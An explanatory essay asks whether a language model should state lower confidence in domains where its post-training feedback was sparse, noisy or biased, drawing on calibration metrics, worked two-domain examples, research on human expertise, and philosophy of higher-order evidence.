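# Should a Language Model Hedge More Where Its Training Feedback Was Weakest?

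## What it means for confidence to follow training feedback

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by predicting what comes next. It will usually answer a question whether or not its answer is right, and wrong answers can read as fluently as right ones, so people who rely on the model want to know how far to trust each answer. The model can state its confidence as a number ("90%") or in words ("probably", "I'm not certain"). It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

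A language model's accuracy varies by subject, and so does the amount of correction it received in training. A program can check a million sums overnight, but checking a million answers about medieval land law requires historians, and no one hires enough of them to do it. Should the model therefore express less confidence about land law than about sums, and if so, why?

*Training feedback* is any signal about the quality of the model's output that is given after the initial training on text, such as a human rating, an example answer, an automatic check or a score from another model. A *domain* is a set of questions, grouped by subject, language, task type or rarity, on which we can measure the model's accuracy separately. *Supervision strength* is how much training feedback a domain received and how accurate and well targeted that feedback was.

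### Text, answers and confidence

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents, and a little over 10% from code and mathematical text. Nothing at this stage marks a statement as true or false, so the model is trained to predict common errors along with everything else.

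Feedback on answers comes later, in post-training. The Olmo 3 models were trained first on example answers to imitate, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is adjusted according to their scores. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For general conversation, a second language model scores the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. Many developers instead use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to predict which replies people will like.

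A model can also receive feedback on its confidence, separately from feedback on its answers. The scoring rules that Ettinger and colleagues describe grade only the answers and don't check stated confidence against the outcome. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know* (2024), graded several open models' answers as right or wrong, then trained the models to predict those grades. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a score for confidence to the reward used in reinforcement learning, because rewarding only correctness does not penalise guessing.

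Language models can be well calibrated without being trained for it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that models that have only been pretrained are remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions when researchers measure confidence by sampling answers repeatedly, and that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks this calibration. Feedback on answers can therefore improve the answers while making the model's confidence less accurate.

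In Olmo 3's training data, a subject's share of the pretraining text can differ greatly from its share of the feedback. Code and mathematics make up at least a tenth of the pretraining text (web pages contain some too), but they supply about half of the 104,869 graded prompts in reinforcement learning for the model's reasoning version. Prompts that test whether the model follows precise instructions bring the share to about 80%, leaving about a fifth for everything else. A subject can also be common in the text and go ungraded. Politics, for example, is one of the 24 topics into which the developers sorted their web pages, but it has no category of its own among the graded prompts. Languages other than English were scarce in both the text and the feedback. The filters on web text kept only English documents, and the multilingual source provides 4,078 of the 200,000 prompts used for pairs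 of better and worse responses.

The number of graded prompts in a domain is a poor guide to what a model learned there, because feedback in one domain can improve performance in another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 chat prompts, using a reward model that had no reference answers. The small model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. A copy of the model trained on mathematics with automatic checks scored 79.8%. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. On a benchmark of open-ended conversation, the mathematics-trained copy scored 29.9%, compared with 61.2% for the chat-trained model.

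### How feedback can be weak

Feedback may be *sparse*. Human preferences are expensive to collect at scale, as Yin and colleagues note, and expert verdicts cost more. Feedback can also be sparse even when there are many prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that automatic checks are often less noisy than human preferences, but that successes may be rare. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the scores are all zero and don't show the training algorithm how to update the model. Ettinger and colleagues drop groups of identical scores for this reason.

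*Noisy* feedback contains random mistakes. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of medical images, where physicians disagree about the same picture. If graders flip a verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, a model with true accuracy $a$ appears to have accuracy $a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1, a model that is right 88% of the time looks right about 80% of the time, and tuning its confidence to those grades will make it underconfident. Penso's results on image classifiers suggest that such noise harms calibration more than training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly argues that post-training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards, so noise may distort the measurement of a model's accuracy in a domain more than it harms learning there.

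Collecting more ratings averages out noise but doesn't correct bias, where the feedback errs in a consistent direction, typically towards whatever pleases the rater. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), citing earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, describes a tendency for people to rate confident-sounding replies higher whether or not they are correct. Reward models show a similar bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an unbiased reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. Every reward model tested scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. A domain with many ratings of this kind would look well supervised if judged by the number of ratings, even though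 they would be training the model to sound sure.

Feedback may also be *absent* because no agreed answer exists, though these cases are easy to overcount. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), standard reinforcement learning with automatic checks fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, since no program can verify the result. But an expert could still recognise a bad contract or a wrong diagnosis, so the feedback there is missing for lack of money or time. By contrast, there is no agreed answer to whether a particular war was just. Developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a judge model to apply, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* warns that the reward then depends strongly on the judge's quality. And without agreement on what counts as right, "right 80% of the time" has no meaning, so a model has nothing to be calibrated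 to.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that a model expresses, in a number or in words. It differs from the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the two diverge because a correct answer may have a dozen phrasings that split the probability, making each look unlikely. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested chat models including ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. In one variant, the models chose phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which the researchers converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

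A *hedge* is wording that lowers the confidence a reader takes from an answer. Readers interpret the same hedge differently, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge with poor calibration unless prompted or trained to do better. In *abstention*, the model goes further and declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". The choice of threshold determines how low confidence must fall before the model abstains.

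Write $c$ for the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Calibration* means that $P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every level $p$ the model uses. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $m$ bins by confidence, computes for each bin $B_i$ the share of right answers $A_i$ and the average confidence $C_i$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

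$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\left|A_i - C_i\right|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (c_j - y_j)^2$$

If an answer has probability $a$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected Brier score is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = a$. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

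A calibrated model can still lack *discrimination*, the ability of its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% each time. Its ECE is perfect, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Ordinary hedging separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones when nobody had asked for a confidence level, which gives an AUROC of 0.56.

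### An example with two domains

Suppose a model attaches 90% to every answer. In domain A, where feedback was plentiful and accurate, it is right 88% of the time. In domain B, where feedback was thin, it is right 62% of the time. An evaluator collects 900 answers from A and 100 from B. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Stated | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
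| Domain A | 900 | 792 | 88% | 90% | 2 points | 0.106 |
| Domain B | 100 | 62 | 62% | 90% | 28 points | 0.314 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 854 | 85.4% | 90% | 4.6 points | 0.127 |

The pooled ECE is 0.046, which many evaluators would accept. The model is overconfident in both domains, so no errors cancel. B's gap is hard to see in the pooled figure because only a tenth of the answers come from B.

Suppose a developer now corrects the overall figure by lowering the stated confidence on every answer to 85.4%. B is still 23.4 points overconfident, but A is now 2.6 points underconfident. This time the errors cancel, so the pooled ECE falls to zero, but the Brier score only falls from 0.127 to 0.125. Stating 88% in A and 62% in B lowers the Brier score to 0.119 and achieves *calibration by domain*, meaning that confidence matches accuracy within each domain as well as on average.

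Real models show the cancelling pattern. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) examined 48 dataset-model pairs, using models that had only been pretrained. Their method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, so it needs no list of subjects. In 18 of the pairs, the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. The study is evidence that averages hide local errors, but it does not explain what causes those errors or show that they follow weak feedback.

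The stricter requirement is called *multicalibration*, which means calibration within every group on a chosen list, even where groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses medicine as its example. If medicine is on the list, predictions are trustworthy on average across medical questions. But that average can still hide miscalibration in a part of medicine the model was taught badly, just as the total hid B's.

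Calibration by domain also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Assigning 88% confidence to every answer in A and 62% to every answer in B gives an AUROC of only 0.59 in the example, because nothing distinguishes the 38 wrong answers in B from the 62 right ones. Kapoor and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to that of someone who speaks only English and keeps a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. The listener recognises which language the friend is speaking and looks up the rate, which gives a sound estimate without any understanding of what the friend said.

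### Two readings of the question

"The model should hedge more where its training feedback was weakest" can mean that it should hedge more because calibration requires it. In domain $d$ the model states its accuracy there as its confidence, $c = a_d$, which gives 62% in B. Weak feedback may explain why accuracy in B is low, but the stated confidence depends only on the accuracy. On this reading, the model needs no special caution in a badly supervised domain where it happens to do well, perhaps through transfer, but needs a lot in a well-supervised domain full of hard questions. For example, the mathematics-trained model of Yin and colleagues had practised on competition problems with an exact automatic check, but solved only 14.3% of the problems from AIME, a harder competition.

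The sentence can also mean that weak feedback is itself a reason to lower confidence further, so that $c = a_d - \delta_d$, where $\delta_d$ grows as supervision weakens. Confidence in B might then be 52% instead of 62%, while a domain with equal accuracy and better feedback stays at 62%. If 62% is the true chance of being right, the discount worsens the expected Brier score by $\delta_d^2$, or 0.01 per answer in B. A defender of the discount has to show either that it has some benefit in return or that nobody can know the 62%.

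## Whether weak feedback is a reason to hedge

In domain B of the example, the model's stated confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 62%, so its confidence is too high. Concluding that confidence should depend on how much feedback the model had in B requires an argument, and justifying confidence below 62% requires a further one. The arguments in favour come from statistics, the psychology of expertise and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is reasonable to believe. The psychologists and philosophers were writing about people, so applying their arguments to language models requires an extra premise.

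### The domain as evidence

The statistical argument is short:

1. A model's confidence should reflect all the evidence it has about whether its answer is right.
2. The domain of a question is evidence of this kind, because accuracy differs between domains even among answers that look equally plausible.
3. So confidence should depend on the domain as well as on the answer.

Overall calibration does not require premise 1. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) points out that several predictors can all be calibrated while giving different probabilities to the same case, so calibrated predictions can still be biased, like the uniform 85.4% in the example. The same post says that doctors may have to show they could not have made a better decision with the information they had. A model that ignores the domain fails that test, since the domain is usually clear from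 the question.

This gets us to calibration by domain. Whether it gets us to feedback depends on what else we know. If an evaluator has measured accuracy in B well, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{domain B, weak feedback}) = P(\text{right} \mid \text{domain B}) = 62\%.$$

Learning that the feedback was weak changes nothing, because whatever harm it did to accuracy is already in the 62%.

In an untested domain, the strength of the training feedback does help predict accuracy. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that evaluators have tested ten weakly supervised domains and ten well-supervised ones. When the model stated 90%, it was right 62% of the time in the weak group and 88% in the strong group. If the model would state 90% on a question from an untested, weakly supervised domain, and nothing else is known, 62% is the best estimate. Lowering the confidence to 62% is an ordinary prediction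 of accuracy rather than a penalty for weak feedback, and it should improve the expected Brier score if the new domain resembles the ten weakly supervised ones already tested.

### What experts learn from feedback

Research on human experts gives a reason to expect weak feedback and misplaced confidence to go together:

1. People's intuitive judgements become trustworthy when their subject has stable regularities and they have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback.
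2. Where those conditions fail, people can feel just as confident.
3. Language models resemble people in both respects.
4. So a confident answer from a weakly supervised domain deserves less trust than its confidence suggests.

The first two premises come from Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying where intuition fails, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition worked. Although they expected to disagree, they mostly agreed. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because early signs of infection exist and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. The political experts Philip Tetlock studied made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think these experts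 failed because large-scale history is too complex to forecast. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the wider research and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while people in other experiments were generally poorly calibrated.

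Kahneman recalls assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army from field tests and an interview. He felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but this feedback summarized many cases, and he remained just as sure about each new candidate. His account is a recollection and doesn't measure calibration. Kahneman and Klein's list of occupations that perform poorly, which includes stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges, doesn't measure it either. The list concerns skill, and unskilled forecasters can still be calibrated.

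Good feedback does not guarantee good calibration either. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, studied four Denver forecasters who averaged 26 years of experience. Two of them chose intervals that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature, and the intervals contained it about as often as stated. The other two were given fixed widths of 5°F and 9°F and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Their probabilities were considerably too high on average. All four worked in the same office and saw how the temperatures turned out. With only two people per method, the experiment can't show whether the difference came from the method or the forecasters, but in either case, people with similar feedback on the same subject can differ greatly in calibration.

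Premise 3 is the weakest. Pretraining gives a language model immediate, unambiguous correction at every token, over an immense number of tokens, although the correction concerns which token came next and not what is true. Models that have only been pretrained can be well calibrated, as the previous section described, so a model with little feedback after pretraining is not necessarily in the position of a stockbroker. However, Kahneman and Klein report that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is, so redundant and flimsy evidence makes them too sure. A model trained on a thousand web pages that repeat the same mistake might become overconfident in a similar way, but only experiments on models can establish that.

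Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by how predictable its subject is and by the person's history of learning it. This is sensible when nobody has a good record of how often the person was right. If such a record exists, the learning history matters much less.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Philosophers use *higher-order evidence* for evidence about how well someone has reasoned, as distinct from evidence about the question they were reasoning about. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of a hospital doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that they have been awake for 36 hours. The hours awake have no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, yet the doctor becomes less confident in the diagnosis. Applied to a model, the argument would run:

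1. Evidence that an unreliable process produced a belief is a reason to lower confidence in the belief, even if the reasoning was in fact sound.
2. Weak feedback in a domain is evidence that the process behind a model's answers there is unreliable.
3. So the model should lower its confidence there.

Premise 1 depends mainly on the clause "even if the reasoning was in fact sound", which Christensen defends with a thought experiment. A drug ruins logical reasoning in 80% of people while leaving them feeling normal. Someone solves a simple logic puzzle correctly, then learns that their coffee contained the drug. They are immune but don't know it. Christensen holds that they should still become less confident, and that this means setting aside, at least partly, a proof they can see is valid. Otherwise they could argue that they must be immune because their answer is right, and every drugged person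 with a wrong answer could argue the same way.

Christensen reports that people he asked about the puzzle disagreed widely about how far confidence should fall. Some would go to 20% or below, some would stay fully confident, and others fell in between. The most definite rule is *calibrationism*, which Schoenfield criticises in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015). In her example, a pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then hears from ground control that pilots at that altitude risk oxygen shortage and get such calculations right only 50% of the time. Calibrationists hold that the pilot's confidence should equal the pilot's expected reliability, estimated without relying on the calculation in doubt, so this pilot should be 50% confident that there is enough fuel.

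Calibrationism counts against the extra discount, even though it lets self-doubt override a sound calculation. It sets confidence at expected reliability, so a calibrationist who knew that the model was right 62% of the time in B would recommend 62% confidence, not 52%.

Schoenfield argues that calibrationism makes rational belief too easy. If rationality only requires matching confidence to expected reliability, someone can reason terribly and still count as rational by applying the right percentage to their conclusion. If the percentage instead applies to whatever the evidence really supports, the result is odd: a pilot who is 60% reliable and wrongly concluded that there was enough fuel should be 60% confident that there isn't. A developer who sets confidence by domain alone has a more practical version of this problem, because a careful derivation and a wild guess both get 62%. The obvious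 remedy is to estimate $P(\text{right} \mid \text{domain, features of the answer})$, which uses evidence from both the domain and the answer.

Other critics reject premise 1. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* that a belief can be rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it isn't. If one correct rule requires the pilot to believe what the fuel gauge implies and another requires them to suspend judgement, something has to settle the conflict. Any master rule that did so would also be open to doubt, since the pilot could receive evidence that they were misapplying it. Conee argues in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's supporting arguments rests on an unjustifiable assumption.

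A developer doesn't need to wait for this debate to be settled. Lasonen-Aarnio asks whether this pilot, who calculated correctly, may rationally stay confident. The developer is like someone choosing a policy for every pilot at that altitude, without being able to tell which of them calculated correctly. If all the pilots say they are 99% confident and half are wrong, their stated confidence is badly calibrated, whether or not the other half were rational to be so confident.

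Premise 2 is harder to defend, because weak feedback differs from a drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports that Katia Vavova and Christensen both distinguish two principles. Under the first, people should revise a belief whenever they lack independent reason to trust it. Under the second, they should revise it only when they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. Vavova and Christensen argue that the first principle leads to scepticism and the second avoids it. Sparse feedback gives a model only a lack of independent support. If that were enough, the model would have to doubt nearly everything it learned from text and was never graded on. But if raters reliably rewarded confident wrong answers in some domain, that bias is a positive reason to expect errors there, much like the message from ground control.

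Higher-order evidence also matters only to some people. Christensen notes that a friend who has not taken the drug can look at the same puzzle and trust the proof completely. Similarly, a reader who can follow each step of a derivation in an obscure branch of mathematics hardly needs to know how the model was trained, so a hedge is most useful on answers the reader cannot check.

### Counting the same doubt twice

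One objection is that a well-calibrated model has no need of a rule about feedback, because its confidence is already right in every domain. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved a theorem that seems to support this. He considers a forecaster who is *coherent*, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Select some of the forecasts by any rule that uses only information available beforehand. Among the first $k$ forecasts, let $p_k$ be the share of selected events that happened and $\pi_k$ the average probability the forecaster gave them. The forecaster must then be certain, with probability 1, that

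$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

as the number of selected forecasts grows without limit. "Every question about land law" is a permissible selection rule. So a coherent forecaster with feedback expects to be calibrated in every domain, and Dawid concludes that one who recalibrates their own forecasts as they go is being incoherent. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, also report a mathematical result that casts doubt on correcting probabilities by means of past calibration curves.

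But the theorem describes what the forecaster expects, which may not be what happens. Dawid finds the result awkward because a coherent forecaster would have to dismiss any evidence of miscalibration, however strong. He remarks that no realistic forecaster would be so sure. The theorem is also compatible with a developer correcting a model's confidence from outside, a problem Dawid explicitly leaves to others.

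The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that an assessor who never learns the outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events if and only if they regard all the events as independent. Answers within a domain are rarely independent. A model that has misunderstood one doctrine of land law will give wrong answers to every question that depends on it. The case for assuming that a model will be calibrated without any adjustment is therefore weakest in the domains where feedback was missing.

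The objection is right about a model that evaluators have found to be calibrated in each domain, where adding a rule does harm. Suppose a developer measures the 28-point gap in B and has the system subtract 28 points from every answer in that domain. If the next version of the model learns to state 62% by itself but the subtraction stays in place, confidence is lowered twice for the same weakness, and users see 34%. The expected Brier score is then $(0.34 - 0.62)^2 + 0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.314$, as bad as when the model stated 90%.

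Developers can avoid this by adjusting the model's stated confidence to match its measured accuracy instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. For each domain, they measure how often the model is right when it states a given confidence, and replace the stated figure with that frequency. If the new version states 62% and is right 62% of the time, the figure doesn't change. They have to repeat the measurement for each version and apply the correction after any other adjustment.

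### When the amount of feedback misleads

A model may also answer well in a domain where it received little feedback, because skill carries over from other domains. In the study by Yin and colleagues, it carried over from chat to mathematics. Lowering their chat-trained model's confidence in mathematics based on the number of graded mathematics prompts would have made it underconfident. People can also learn some things from few examples, and Kahneman and Klein observe that a child doesn't need thousands to tell dogs from cats.

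Kahneman and Klein describe professional expertise as *fractionated*, meaning that a person can be skilled at some tasks in a field and poor at others that seem similar. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgements and little on their long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein think this encourages overconfidence, because the confidence people gain from success at short-term judgements carries over to long-term ones.

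Even if accuracy carries over, calibration may not. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that people who learned to state better probabilities improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Transfer is therefore a good reason not to lower confidence just because feedback was scarce, but it gives little reason to assume that confidence will be right in a neighbouring domain. Accuracy and confidence should both be measured there.

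Plentiful feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term *wicked environment* for a setting in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His feedback was plentiful and clear, and each new case made him more confident in his hunches. Raters who prefer confident replies can similarly reinforce a model's mistakes, and if several developers use the same ratings, their models may give the same wrong answers. A model might therefore need to hedge more in a domain where it received plentiful feedback than in one where it received little.

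A defender of the discount can reply that supervision strength includes how accurate and well aimed the feedback was, so a domain full of bad ratings counts as weakly supervised. That is true by definition, but it makes the discount hard to apply. To learn that the raters were wrong, someone has to check a sample of the model's answers independently. That check also gives them an estimate of the model's accuracy, which they can use directly instead of the discount.

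### A record the model cannot see

A model has no list of what its trainers graded, so telling it to hedge where its feedback was weak invites it to guess where that was, perhaps from what people generally write about the weaknesses of language models. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar limit in people, who usually don't know where their intuitions came from and who can't tell a sound intuition from a faulty one by how it feels.

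Yet some professionals recognise the limits of their competence. Kahneman and Klein mention weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. A structural engineer can see that a question belongs to chemical engineering without examining where a hunch about it came from. Kahneman and Klein suggest that experts are good at detecting unusual features of a situation but poor at detecting flaws in their own thinking. A model could likewise classify a question as land law and use its developer's accuracy figure for that field. Kapoor and colleagues' English speaker does the same with a spreadsheet of a friend's mistakes in each language.

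A review of 136 studies, cited by Kahneman and Klein, gives some reason to prefer the spreadsheet to introspection even when both are available. The review compared expert judgement with mechanical formulas, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since a formula always gives the same result for the same information.

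So the objection defeats a rule that relies on the model's own sense of how it was trained, but not one that relies on the developer's records. A company that builds a product on another company's model often can't use such records because it doesn't know what feedback the model received, so it will have to test the model's accuracy itself.

### What remains of the extra discount

Calibration by domain is still justified despite all of these objections, provided the correction is based on measured accuracy where available and doesn't repeat a doubt the model has already expressed. The statistical argument is the main support for it. Research on experts gives another reason to expect overconfidence where feedback was thin, and work on higher-order evidence explains why a model's answer can deserve less confidence than its reasoning seems to support.

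None of the arguments justifies lowering a well-measured 62% to 52%. That would require a reason to think the 62% is too high. Suppose graders could settle only half of the questions in B, and the model was right on 62% of those. If it is right on 40% of the questions they couldn't settle, its accuracy across B is 51%. Weak feedback makes this situation more likely, because a shortage of people who can grade answers hampers both training and testing. Someone who lowers the figure for this reason is still calibrating by domain, using a better estimate of the model's accuracy, rather than adding an extra discount.

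If bad legal advice does more harm than needless caution, that is a reason to act differently at 62%, such as by consulting a lawyer or having the model abstain, rather than a reason to err low. A model that states 52% instead builds one guess about the stakes into the number and misinforms every user whose stakes are different.

### Lowering confidence or disclosing how well tested it is

Weak feedback often leaves people unsure how accurate a model is in a domain, but that uncertainty is not a reason for the model to state lower confidence. Suppose the best estimate of accuracy is 62% in each of two domains. In one, evaluators have graded 5,000 answers. In the other, nobody has graded any, and the developer thinks accuracy is equally likely to be 42% or 82%. When several accuracies are possible, stating their average gives the lowest expected Brier score, so the model should state 62% in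 both domains.

A user should still treat the two domains differently. Someone who relies on 100 answers from the tested domain can expect about 62 to be right. In the untested domain, they will probably get either about 42 or about 82. The user also learns more from checking an answer in the untested domain than in the tested one, where one more result barely changes the estimate. If the first answer in the untested domain is right, the estimate for the next one rises to 68%, and if it is wrong, the estimate falls to 51%.

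The model can disclose weak feedback separately from its estimate by saying, "I'd put this at about 60%, but nobody has tested how accurate I am on questions like this one." If it hedged by saying only "52%", the user would learn neither its best estimate nor how little evidence supports it.

A model that discloses its unreliability still needs to state the right number. It might keep stating 90% in B and add that it is unreliable on the subject. This resembles *level-splitting* in epistemology, the view that the pilot should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that this confidence is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sophie Horowitz's objection that a pilot who did this repeatedly could count each confident conclusion as a success and infer from this record that their reasoning had never been faulty. A model that states 62% and adds that the figure is poorly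 tested avoids the contradiction, because 62% already accounts for the expected errors and the disclosure is only about how far off that figure might be.

Weak testing, rather than weak feedback, calls for disclosure. The two often occur together, but not always. Historians might grade 2,000 of a model's answers on medieval land law only to evaluate it, with the grades never used in training. The model would have had almost no feedback on the subject, but its confidence there could still be as well tested as its confidence in arithmetic.

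## Rating how well each domain was taught

A rating of supervision strength is most useful for domains where nobody has measured the model's accuracy, because the developer can use it to choose which tested domains to base an estimate on. The rating should include an indicator only if it helps predict errors. The best-studied indicator is the amount of pretraining text on a subject, which isn't a form of feedback but matters because the model has less knowledge for feedback to build on when that text is scarce.

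### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each question and compared the counts with models' accuracy. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A program called an entity linker matched names to database entries, so that different names for one person counted together. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about ten thousand.

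Human raters who could see the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full web corpus and once after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many documents but barely changed on those with few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents causes much of the difference in accuracy.

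Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions about rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line to human accuracy gives more than $10^{18}$ parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had.

That estimate now looks far too pessimistic about what models can store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them, meaning they could supply the fact when given the passage leading up to it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts (those from the least visited fifth of pages) and 99.5% of the popular ones (those from the most visited fifth). Rare facts were still harder to retrieve.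 Without that passage, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason before answering narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

A low document count therefore used to be a sign that the model lacked a fact, and is now more often a sign that the model may fail to recall it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the right Wikipedia paragraph, the models were more accurate on rare facts than on common ones. Document counts should thus predict accuracy less well for a model that can search the web.

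Counting is also slow and imprecise. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. In a sample of 300 documents identified as relevant, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something related. Totals by topic take less computing. *Olmix* (2026), for instance, lists 170 billion tokens on crime and law in one web corpus, but that total doesn't show how much of the text concerns a particular small country. And in any count, a page that repeats a common mistake is treated as support.

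### Popularity as a substitute

Most people outside the company can't count documents in its training data, but they can look up how popular a subject is. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted people, films, books and other entries by measures such as votes or the number of recorded facts. They cut each list into a head, torso and tail that each held a third of the total popularity. Over 99.9% of film titles fell in the tail. GPT-4's accuracy on their questions was as follows:

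| Domain | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% |
| Academic research | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% |

How well a model answers depends on both the domain and the popularity of the thing asked about. GPT-4 did only a little better on the best-known academic entries than on obscure films, so a popularity ranking within one domain can't be applied to another. When Sun and colleagues instead ranked questions by how common the attribute was (such as a birthplace or a sister college), they found no consistent pattern across models.

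The table overstates the problem for anyone setting confidence, because GPT-4 could answer "unsure" and often did. Across all four domains, it got 40.3% of head questions and 19.0% of tail questions right, a gap of 21 points. Of the questions it tried to answer, it got 63% and 54% right, a gap of 9 points.

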